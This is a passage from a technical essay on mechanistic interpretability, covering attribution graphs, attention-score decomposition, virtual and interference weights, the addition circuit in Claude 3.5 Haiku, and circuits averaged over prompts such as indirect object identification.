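One might doubt that a trace of a single run explains much. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. A pruned graph often needs hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges to account for one word.

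The best reply is that the regularities are in the trace's parts. A "Texas" feature responds to many texts, so citing it connects this run with others, just as citing the truck's momentum connects Barthes's injuries with other collisions. If this is right, a trace needs some generality to explain even a single run well. Olah's toy transcoder has a feature that lacks this generality because it responds to only one memorized list. A graph made of such features would link the prompt to the right answer but explain almost nothing.

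### When removing a cause changes nothing

An accurate trace supports singular claims about production, such as that one feature contributed a certain amount to another on this prompt. Claims about relevance concern what would have happened without that contribution, and the size of an edge can be a poor predictor of that.

Consider a feature that fires when its input exceeds 1. Source A supplies 1.2 and source B supplies 1.5:

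| Sources present | Total input | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.7 | Yes |
| B only | 1.5 | Yes |
| A only | 1.2 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | No |

The feature still fires if either source alone is removed. As in the case of the two soldiers, neither source is a cause by the but-for test, but the two together are a cause on Halpern's revised definition. The graph shows two substantial edges, which is correct as a record of what produced the activation.

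Now suppose that the sources supply 0.6 and 0.7. The total is 1.3, so the feature fires, but removing either source stops it. Yet if we rescale the edges to add up to 1, as researchers do when they prune a graph, the two cases look nearly the same, with A's share at 0.44 in the first and 0.46 in the second. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, discusses circuits in terms of logic gates. In those terms, the first feature acts as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate.

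Someone with the original edge weights and the threshold could work out the difference by subtraction. The answer also depends on what we want to explain. In the first case, removing A doesn't stop the feature from firing but lowers its activation from 2.7 to 1.5, which could matter downstream. A and B are both relevant to how strongly the feature fires, though neither is relevant to whether it fires. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that the philosopher David Lewis similarly extended his theory of causation to include influence on how or when an event occurs.

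Mueller's main concern is that looking for causes by changing one component at a time systematically misses components when several are each sufficient for an effect. A trace has an advantage here because it records a component's contribution whether or not the effect depended on it. Ameisen and colleagues similarly warn against requiring every part of a mechanism to be necessary, since models often run several mechanisms in parallel.

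Parallel paths do not always make one another redundant. On the Michael Jordan prompt, one path favors sports in general, and another favors basketball and counts against football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer. The graph showed the two paths, but only an intervention could confirm that both mattered.

Long chains raise a further problem, because the output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A. Mueller retells an example from Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

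The same thing can happen in a graph. If a feature raises an output's score by 0.5 along one path and lowers it by 0.5 along another, removing the feature leaves the score unchanged. An influence score that ignores signs would still count both paths. Mueller expects dependence to fail to carry over in this way in most neural networks, because each unit has many inputs and many routes around it. So even a perfectly faithful graph would not show that an early feature made a difference to the answer. Showing that would require changing the feature and looking at the output.

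Looking only for effects on the output can miss steps that help explain how the model reached its answer. In Pythia 70M, a small open model, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature for "the next item" but nothing leading into it. Mueller then looked for what activated that feature instead of what affected the output. The new circuit contained early features that detect particular numbers, followed by features for sequences of numbers and then features for increasing sequences.

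### Why the model attended to "Sally"

Some traces leave out the most important part of the explanation because they take the attention patterns as given. In one prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a narrator recalls happy visits to Aunt Sally, then starts a sentence about sad times that stops after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows "Sally" features at the earlier mention feeding directly into the output. This is accurate but explains little, because it omits the induction pattern by which the model copied the name: "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time, and "Aunt" had just appeared again. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses this and that older methods could explain it.

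In terms of the two senses of "cause", the trace correctly records what produced the answer but misses something relevant to it. The first "Aunt" helped determine where the model attended, and so which name it copied. If the story had begun with "Uncle Sally", the model would presumably have been less likely to repeat the name. The local replacement model cannot show this, because its attention patterns stay the same whatever happens to the "Aunt" features.

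The same failure is less obvious in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it chose B. The graph traced this choice to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

Kamath and colleagues addressed the problem by breaking down the attention scores, which the model computes before it turns them into an attention pattern. Each score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that receives information (the query) and the one that it may come from (the key). If we write both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

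score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and gⱼ are the same for the key position, and W is a matrix in the attention head that is the same for every prompt. For example, if the activations are 2 and 3 and the directions match with a strength of 0.5, that pair adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, so they know which scores to examine.

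The researchers found two steps in how Haiku completed the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At the first "Sally", some attention heads attended to a title before a name and copied over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the calculation of these heads' attention, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

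They had to intervene on between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts. If so, the later head resembles Billy's rock, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed. A trace of the ordinary run does not show this backup, because the later head was not attending to "Sally" in that run.

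On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on 1945, especially when the context called for choosing an option. Suppressing these features on B and adding them to A or C shifted the model's answer. How the model recognized 1945 as correct is only partly clear, because error terms hide much of what activated the "correct answer" features.

The extended method uses features trained on the residual stream instead of transcoder features, so effects that pass through the MLP layers are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that the results may be highly "local" to the prompt. A fuller explanation of one run may therefore be less useful for other runs. The scores also don't fully explain the attention pattern, since positions compete for attention and a high score matters only relative to the other scores.

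Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to trace. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with sparse units and recovers an induction circuit in a two-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with separate nodes for attention for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions in which queries and keys match, some for categories of meaning and others for tracking which items belong together.

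Results from different methods sometimes agree. Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku gives the opposite of "petit" in French, "opposite" features on the query side guide the relevant heads. Without those features, the model tended to offer synonyms for "small". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* studied a retrained model that turns "large" into "small". Five pairs of positions and heads carried 80 percent of the attribution between the two concepts. "Opposite" features were also involved, but on the key side.

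### Why the model did not refuse

A trace can also miss a cause because it includes only active features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, choosing a name that the model would not know. Haiku apologized and said that it couldn't find a record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". An ordinary trace of the second answer shows features for Jordan and for sports, but none for refusing.

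The trace of the Batkin prompt contains the missing part, a group of "can't answer" features that the format of a conversation with an assistant seems to activate by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Once Lindsey and colleagues knew about these features, they looked for them in the Jordan prompt and found them inactive or much weaker, because features for known people and known answers were suppressing them.

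Recognizing Jordan therefore helped cause the answer both by activating features for basketball and by suppressing features that would have produced an apology. The suppression works like Pam's release of the catapult, which launched the rock by removing something that was holding it back. An account that follows only what was active will leave out causes of this kind.

Interventions mostly support the explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, and once chess. Suppressing these features on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". In *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had already found directions for familiar and unfamiliar entities, and used them to make a model refuse questions about entities it knew. But the circuit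 is probably only part of the mechanism, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse on the Jordan prompt, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

The same comparison helps to explain a mistake. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he didn't co-write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name a paper. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy prompt, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Haiku declined to answer that prompt too. It seems to have treated the familiar name as evidence that it could answer.

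So even an explanation of a single answer may need a second prompt. Researchers can run the Batkin prompt to see what the model would have done without a familiar name. This tells them which inactive features to look for. The second prompt isn't meant to show that the mechanism is common, and the claim that recognizing Jordan prevented a refusal is still a claim about one prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest making the comparison without a second prompt, by switching off active features one at a time and recording which inactive features become active. This would not require guessing the right contrast, but it might miss a feature that several others suppress at once, just as removing one of two sufficient causes does not change the effect.

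The contrast also has to fit the question. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red, and it answered "Yes" and "No". In both runs the features on "banana" fed into the judgment, and no clear difference explained the opposite answers. Comparing the runs showed that different attention heads had carried the information. One set responded when the color fitted the fruit, and another when it did not. The researchers turned a "Yes" into a "No" by changing the color features that these heads received.

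A prompt about an unknown fruit would have been a poor substitute, since it would probably have activated features for unfamiliar things. Similarly, comparing Jordan with Batkin helps explain why Haiku answered instead of refusing, but comparing Jordan with a football player would better explain why it said "basketball" and not "football".

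## From one prompt to the weights: the addition circuit

A trace of "36+59=" covers only one sum. One way to learn about other sums is to look for parts of the trace that do not depend on the prompt. Training fixes the features and the direct connections between them. So if a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5", the same connection exists when the model works on 16+29 or 76+19. We can know this without tracing those sums, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the connection on them.

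### Virtual weights and interference

The strength of such a connection is a virtual weight. Its formula is the one for the strength of a connection in a trace, without the effects of attention and normalization:

V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)) · e_t,

where d_s(ℓ) is again the vector that the source s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of the target t. Suppose the source writes (0.3, 2) to one layer and (0.2, −1) to the next, and the target's encoder vector is (1, 0). The two written vectors add up to (0.5, 1), so the virtual weight is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5. Leaving normalization aside, a source with an activation of 4 then adds 2 to the target's pre-activation on any prompt.

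Virtual weights therefore describe how features affect one another at a single position, such as the equals sign, but not how the information got to that position.

Virtual weights also include many connections that seem to do nothing. In their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games. Its strongest virtual weights linked it to a similar feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, but also to many features with no clear relation to games.

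The cause is that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. In a plane, for example, two directions can be perpendicular, but a third has to overlap with at least one of them. A feature that writes in its own direction therefore also writes a little in directions that unrelated features read. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the resulting connections interference weights and regard them as essentially noise, which makes the model's predictions worse or at least does not improve them. Avoiding this noise was their team's main reason for studying single prompts. In a trace, a connection between two features matters only if both are active, which removes most of the interference.

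Ameisen and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by checking the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million text tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They call this suggestive, since a sample can miss features that are only rarely active together.

A small model allows a more direct demonstration. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a single-layer transformer that can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with a final "E". The last text token before the "E" is "IN", and its largest direct connection to any output favors "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

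An interference weight still supports a true causal claim. If the source were active, it would change the target's input by the corresponding amount, just as eating a kilogram of uranium-235 would kill someone even if nobody ever eats one. But an explanation of how a model adds has to cite connections that operate when the model adds. Interference weights may matter for other purposes. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

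### Weighting connections by how often they operate

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features behave together in a large sample of text. Ameisen and colleagues use two such measures. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

ERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a_s × 1(a_t > 0)],

where E is the average over the sample, a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 when it is not. ERA is the average amount that the source contributes through the direct connection, counting only the cases in which the target is active.

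Features are often harder to interpret when they are only weakly active. The target-weighted version, TWERA, therefore gives more weight to cases in which the target is strongly active:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t].

Suppose the virtual weight is 0.5 and the two features have these activations on four prompts:

| Prompt | Source | Target | Source, if the target is active | Source × target |
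|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

ERA is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and TWERA is 0.5 × 3.5 / 1 = 1.75. If we add four more prompts on which neither feature is active, ERA halves to 0.375, but TWERA stays at 1.75. ERA is therefore higher for connections that operate often, while TWERA measures how much the source contributes when the target is active, however rarely that happens.

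Suppose the target had been active on prompts 2 and 4 instead. On every prompt, one of the two activations would be 0, so both scores would be 0 whatever the virtual weight was. This is how the scores remove interference. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many unrelated concepts disappeared from the top of the list, but the similar feature and ultimate frisbee remained.

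The same arithmetic can hide suppression. If the virtual weight were −5, the source might have kept the target inactive on prompts 1 and 3, but the scores would still be 0. For example, when Haiku recognizes Michael Jordan, features for known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. If the suppression is only partial, both features are active and the scores are negative. Complete suppression gives scores of 0, the same as for two unrelated features, so the most reliable suppression is the hardest to detect from the scores.

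For some of the connections in their one-layer model, Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the target's activation would have been without the connection. Suppose the source's activation is 2, the virtual weight is −3, the target's other inputs add up to 4 and its threshold is 1. The source subtracts 6, which leaves −2, so the target is inactive. Without the connection, the target's activation would be 4. The effect of the connection is therefore 0 − 4 = −4, whereas ERA would record nothing.

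Another weakness of TWERA is that it gives strong scores to many extremely small virtual weights, as Ameisen and colleagues found, so its ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights* that this makes it sensitive to the choice of dataset. A sample with more arithmetic could give the same connection a different score. A TWERA score is therefore a general causal claim about what one feature tends to contribute to another in a certain body of text, much as Sober's measure of how much difference smoking makes to heart attacks is relative to a population. The virtual weight alone is independent of the prompt, but it does not show whether the model ever uses the connection.

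### The trace of 36+59

Interference is easier to avoid in a narrow domain, where researchers can ignore every feature that is never active. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition. They first traced how Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". To label the features in the trace, they used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity on a square grid with a along one side and b along the other. A feature that responds when the second number ends in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes, and one that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band.

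The plots suggested three kinds of feature. "Add" features register one of the two numbers, "lookup table" features register a combination of the two, and "sum" features register a property of the result. In the trace of 36+59 they form separate paths:

| Kind of feature | Last-digit path | Magnitude path |
|---|---|---|
| Add | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | One number is around 30, the other around 59 |
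| Lookup table | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 |
| Sum | The sum ends in 5 | The sum is near 92 |

The full trace has a second, more precise magnitude path. Together the paths activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model writes 95. Neither the estimate of about 92 nor the final digit 5 would be enough alone, but 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

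It may seem odd that the model needs lookup features, since a feature could apparently respond to the sum directly. Ameisen and colleagues show why this is impossible. If a feature reads the two numbers separately, its pre-activation h is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, plus a constant. It follows that

h(1+4) + h(2+3) = h(1+3) + h(2+4),

because both sides contain the same four amounts. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold for 1+4 and for 2+3. But then at least one of the terms on the right would be above the threshold too, and the feature would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, which do not add up to 5. There has to be an intermediate step.

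This argument is unusual in mechanistic interpretability because it supports a general claim without sampling prompts. It follows from how the features work, so it also holds for sums nobody has tested. But it shows only that some intermediate step must exist, and we need the trace to see that the model has a feature for 6 and 9.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the trace by setting groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal values. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the rest of the last-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact. The model then output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still 9, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model output 91.

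The researchers warn against reading much into such numbers. Features never have negative activations on ordinary prompts, so there is little reason to expect a neat rule. The changes in other features are better evidence. Reversing the rough-size features weakened the magnitude path but did not affect the last-digit path, so the two paths seem to be separate. Reversing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, which fits the idea that this path selects the exact number from an approximate range.

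### From one sum to 10,000

To extend the result to addition in general, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the plots. For example, features for a number ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on. The published graph for the 18-layer model contains 2,931 features and has a similar structure. That model's features are less precise, however, and it gets 98.6 percent of the sums right, compared with 100 percent for Haiku.

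The general graph works like the biologists' schema "DNA → RNA → protein". It connects features for the two last digits to a lookup feature for that pair, and the lookup feature to one for the last digit of the sum. In the trace of 36+59, these digits are 6, 9 and 5, and in a trace of 37+58 they would presumably be 7, 8 and 5. Here we can tell from the weights which details of the trace can be replaced and with what, which is hard to tell from a single instance.

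Features at every stage of the graph act directly on the output, so the graph doesn't describe a single procedure that ends in an answer. The lookup feature for 6 and 9, for example, makes every number ending in 5 somewhat more likely. Almost no feature represents the whole answer until the last layers. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier analyzed neurons and described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues add the connections between the heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the computation in terms of periodic patterns in how the model represents numbers. Their description largely agrees with that of Ameisen and colleagues, but some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that there may be a simpler way to divide up the computation.

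The general graph also leaves out the trace's earlier steps, since it starts once information about both numbers has reached the equals sign. It shows which connections are available across the 10,000 prompts, while the detailed interventions concern 36+59. The same interventions on 37+58 would probably give similar results, but the weights alone do not guarantee this.

"Addition" here means sums in one format, but some of the same features are active in very different contexts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 helps Haiku predict the year 1995, apparently because the model adds the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So part of the mechanism is more general than the set of prompts that revealed it. But to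 use this part on a citation, the model first has to work out that it should add and find the two numbers, and the general graph doesn't cover either step.

Addition is an unusually favorable case. Researchers can run every input in the format, so a feature's plot shows exactly when it is active in that domain. For most features, they have to guess what the feature represents from examples of text. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled the addition features from such examples, they mistook the lookup feature for 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in the examples. Nobody can list all the requests that a model should refuse, and the researchers expect dozens of features related to refusal to be much harder to tell apart.

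They had some success there too. Features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, as one would hope. But they mostly found prompt-independent connections difficult to understand.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

A general mechanism also needs parts that recur, and features often recur less than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Traces of such prompts tend to contain features that seem to mean "say 'during'", but no feature was active on all twelve.

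This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features in place of one broad one. There might be separate features for different contexts in which "during" fits. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases. For example, a feature for U.S. cities may respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

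Because features split, counting the features that two traces share is a risky way to judge whether the prompts share a mechanism. If one prompt activates "during" feature A and another activates "during" feature B, the traces share no "during" feature, even if A and B receive the same inputs and do the same job. Whether the mechanism is the same then depends on the grain of the description, as it did for the truck that hit Barthes. Part of this grain comes from the transcoder, not the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as they enlarged the transcoder, while Haiku stayed the same. A smaller transcoder would give broader features but leave more of the computation in the error terms.

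Their solution is to group related features by hand, as they did with the three features for "Digital". They call such a group a supernode, and one could contain all the features that promote "during". To calculate how strongly one supernode acts on another, they first rescale the edges into each feature so that they add up to 1. The edge from group S to group T is then

Σ_t x_t (Σ_s A(s→t)) / Σ_t x_t,

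where s runs over the features in S, t runs over those in T, A(s→t) is the rescaled edge and x_t is the share of t's input that comes from outside its own group. For example, suppose T has two features. The first gets 0.8 of its input from outside the group, including 0.4 from S. The second gets 0.2 from outside, including 0.1 from S. The edge is

(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.34.

A plain average would give 0.25. The formula gives less weight to the second feature because it mostly duplicates the rest of its group.

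Grouping features into supernodes allows a single claim to cover both "during" prompts, that each activates some feature that promotes the word. But the grouping takes a lot of work and probably discards information, because grouped features may differ in ways that matter on other prompts. Some groups contain features that fit only loosely. The Michael Jordan group included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

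Grouping also affects how much the traces can prove. Ameisen and colleagues group features by their role in a given prompt, and they note that different members may be active on different prompts, which makes generalization hard to study. If someone groups features A and B because both seem to promote "during", the group's activity on both prompts is not independent evidence of a shared mechanism. Forming the group on some prompts and testing what it does on others would give better evidence. In the addition study, the plots provide a partial check because they show whether two features respond to the same sums.

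### Other attempts at prompt-independent circuits

Since 2025, researchers have become better at separating useful connections from interference, but they have made less progress toward finding a general circuit for a complex behavior in a large language model.

One of the clearest tests comes from image recognition. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on three vision transformers and multiplied each virtual weight by how often the two features were active together. (In the example with four prompts, this would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.) For each of 50 kinds of object, they took the ten most important features in the resulting circuit and replaced their activations with average values. The table shows the share of images that each model then classified correctly:

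| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by virtual weight alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by both | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined score identified important features better than either of its components alone in all three models, though the advantage was modest in DINO. This is good evidence that virtual weights contain information about what a model uses. But the test evaluated features, so it does not show that each connection in the circuit is correct. Chen and colleagues call their circuits input-invariant, but the co-activation figures come from a set of images and, like ERA and TWERA, miss complete suppression.

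Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried to do without such figures. Their method, WeightLens, describes a feature by the text tokens to which it has exceptionally strong connections, either directly or through earlier features. It then runs the model to check that those text tokens activate the feature. It produced a validated description for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2, but for only 32.7 percent in a small Gemma model and 25.4 percent in a small Llama model. Most of the failures were features that depend on context, and some strong connections did not hold in every context. Weights alone are therefore most informative about features that respond to particular words, which are not the features most needed to explain how a model reasons.

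Even a perfect filter for interference might leave too much to read. When Turner and colleagues rewrote their one-layer transformer as direct connections between text tokens, positions, features and outputs, its 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights. They scored each weight by its estimated effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the model's average prediction error, about 3.4 nats (a unit of information), by only 0.01. But when they individually removed each weight in a random sample, they found that nearly half helped the predictions on average, if only slightly. That leaves tens of millions of useful connections in a model far smaller than Haiku.

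They estimate that about 2.4 percent of the weights account for 90 percent of the total benefit, so one could drop the rest and lose only a little, but that would still leave more than twice as many numbers as the original model has. They conclude that removing interference is "necessary but not sufficient", and that researchers probably need better units than the present features. This fits the "during" test, where the connections were not the problem.

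Another approach is to train a model whose connections are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then isolated the part responsible for each of several simple tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the resulting circuits, which are detailed down to individual neurons, as "global rather than datapoint dependent". That makes them closer to a type mechanism than a single trace is. However, sparser models are less capable, and the method had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits also describe only the sparse models, not the ordinary ones that people use. Turner and colleagues report that Jacob Drori, in a replication, found that such circuits, though small and easy to interpret, can misrepresent how even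 the sparse model computes its answers.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025) applies the idea to the substitute and leaves the original model unchanged. During training, the method learns which virtual weights to switch off, so each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This would remove interference without averaging over a dataset afterward, but the results are preliminary. A sparser substitute could also leave out connections that the original model uses, so its circuits would need the same tests in the original model as any single trace.

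## Comparing traces across prompts for the same task

Most tasks, unlike two-digit addition, have no complete list of inputs to run. For these tasks, researchers can check whether a mechanism recurs by tracing the model on many prompts and comparing the traces. An older and more common practice is to look for a single circuit that accounts for a whole set of prompts on average.

### The circuit for an average prompt

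The best-known example is indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads in seven classes.

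The circuit's supposed algorithm is to find all the names, rule out any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the text, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

To find such a circuit, researchers typically score each part of the model on many prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a part e on a prompt x as

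S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, e from x′) − Y(x, e from x),

where Y measures how strongly the model favors the right answer and x′ is an altered prompt, for example one with different names. The score is the change in Y when e behaves as it would on the altered prompt and the rest of the model still receives x. Researchers then average the scores over the prompts and keep the parts with a large enough average effect.

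A circuit found by averaging effects across prompts may not describe what the model does on any of them. Suppose the model uses parts a and b on half of the prompts and parts c and d on the other half, and each part has an effect of 1 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. All four parts then have an average effect of 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 gives a circuit of a, b, c and d, which the model never runs as a whole, and a threshold of 0.6 gives no circuit at all. If the model instead uses a and b on 70 percent of the prompts, the average effect is 0.7 for a and b and 0.3 for c and d. A threshold of 0.5 then gives a circuit of a and b, which is right for those prompts and wrong for the other 30 percent.

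Checking whether the four-part circuit reproduces the model's answers would not reveal its problem. The circuit would give the right answer on every prompt, because it contains the two parts needed for each one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, raise a related worry about natural text. Some prompts chosen to study copying may also involve arithmetic, so the average circuit for copying may contain a path for arithmetic. They therefore computed a separate circuit for every ten prompts and counted how often each path occurred. They attributed a path to a skill only if it was missing from the circuits for two altered versions of the text, which removed the skill but kept other possible sources of the same answer. In GPT-2 Small, cutting the paths they found nearly always changed the output, while cutting 500 random paths had much less effect. Counting paths keeps some of the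 variation that an average discards, although each circuit is still an average over ten prompts.

Averaging across positions within a single prompt can also hide where a component matters. For example, a head that detects repeated names matters at the second "John" and probably nowhere else in the sentence. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) note that automatic methods treated components as equally relevant at every position. Their method scores positions separately. To compare prompts of different lengths, it first marks the stretches of text that play similar roles. The resulting circuits offered a better trade-off between size and faithfulness to the model.

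### Prompts that should break the algorithm

An average circuit could still be general if it also worked on prompts not used to find it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by adding "Mary was happy" to the middle of the text. Both names now occur twice before the blank, so an algorithm that rules out repeated names would rule out both. Another version mentions Mary a third time.

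The table shows how far the score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John", on average over 200 prompts of each kind:

| Times the right name appears | Whole model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 Small could still do the task after the change. A difference of 2.12 means that, between the right name and the wrong one, it gave the right name a probability of about 89 percent. More surprisingly, the original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain.

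This happens because researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values, which blocks any information that would travel along other paths. On ordinary prompts, only the second "John" has an important path to the heads that detect repetition, so the original circuit includes no such path from "Mary". On the new prompts, the test therefore blocks the information that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit rules out John and gets the right answer, but the whole model processes both repetitions, and some of the heads involved attend about equally to both.

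Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the altered prompts. The new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. The circuit for two mentions of Mary needed 10 more connections, and the one for three mentions needed 20. These additions made the circuits perform worse than the original one, which brought their performance closer to the model's.

The circuit's heads and most of its connections carried over, but its three-step algorithm did not. Both the model and the new circuit for two mentions did better when the correct name came first, and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first. Averaging over both orders hides this difference.

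### Tracing attention one prompt at a time

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace each prompt separately instead of averaging across prompts. They use a method called ACC++ to study why each attention head attended where it did. ACC++ needs only one run of the original model on each prompt, with no replacement model or altered prompts.

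For each head, the method uses the fixed matrix that determines how well two positions match. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this matrix into pairs of directions. If the residual stream at the attending position is the sum of what earlier components wrote there, the head's attention score is

score = Σᵢ Σₖ (oᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x).

Here oᵢ is what component i wrote at the attending position, x is the residual stream at the position it attends to, uₖ and vₖ are a pair of directions, and σₖ is the strength of that pair. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal. The method then traces the head's attention as follows:

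1. It estimates how much each signal contributed to the attention that the head paid to a particular position.
2. It removes the signals in order of importance, recalculating the attention each time, until the attention falls below a threshold.
3. It treats the removed signals as the cause of the attention, and repeats the procedure for any attention heads that sent them.

It does the same for signals at the position that receives the attention. The trace starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backward.

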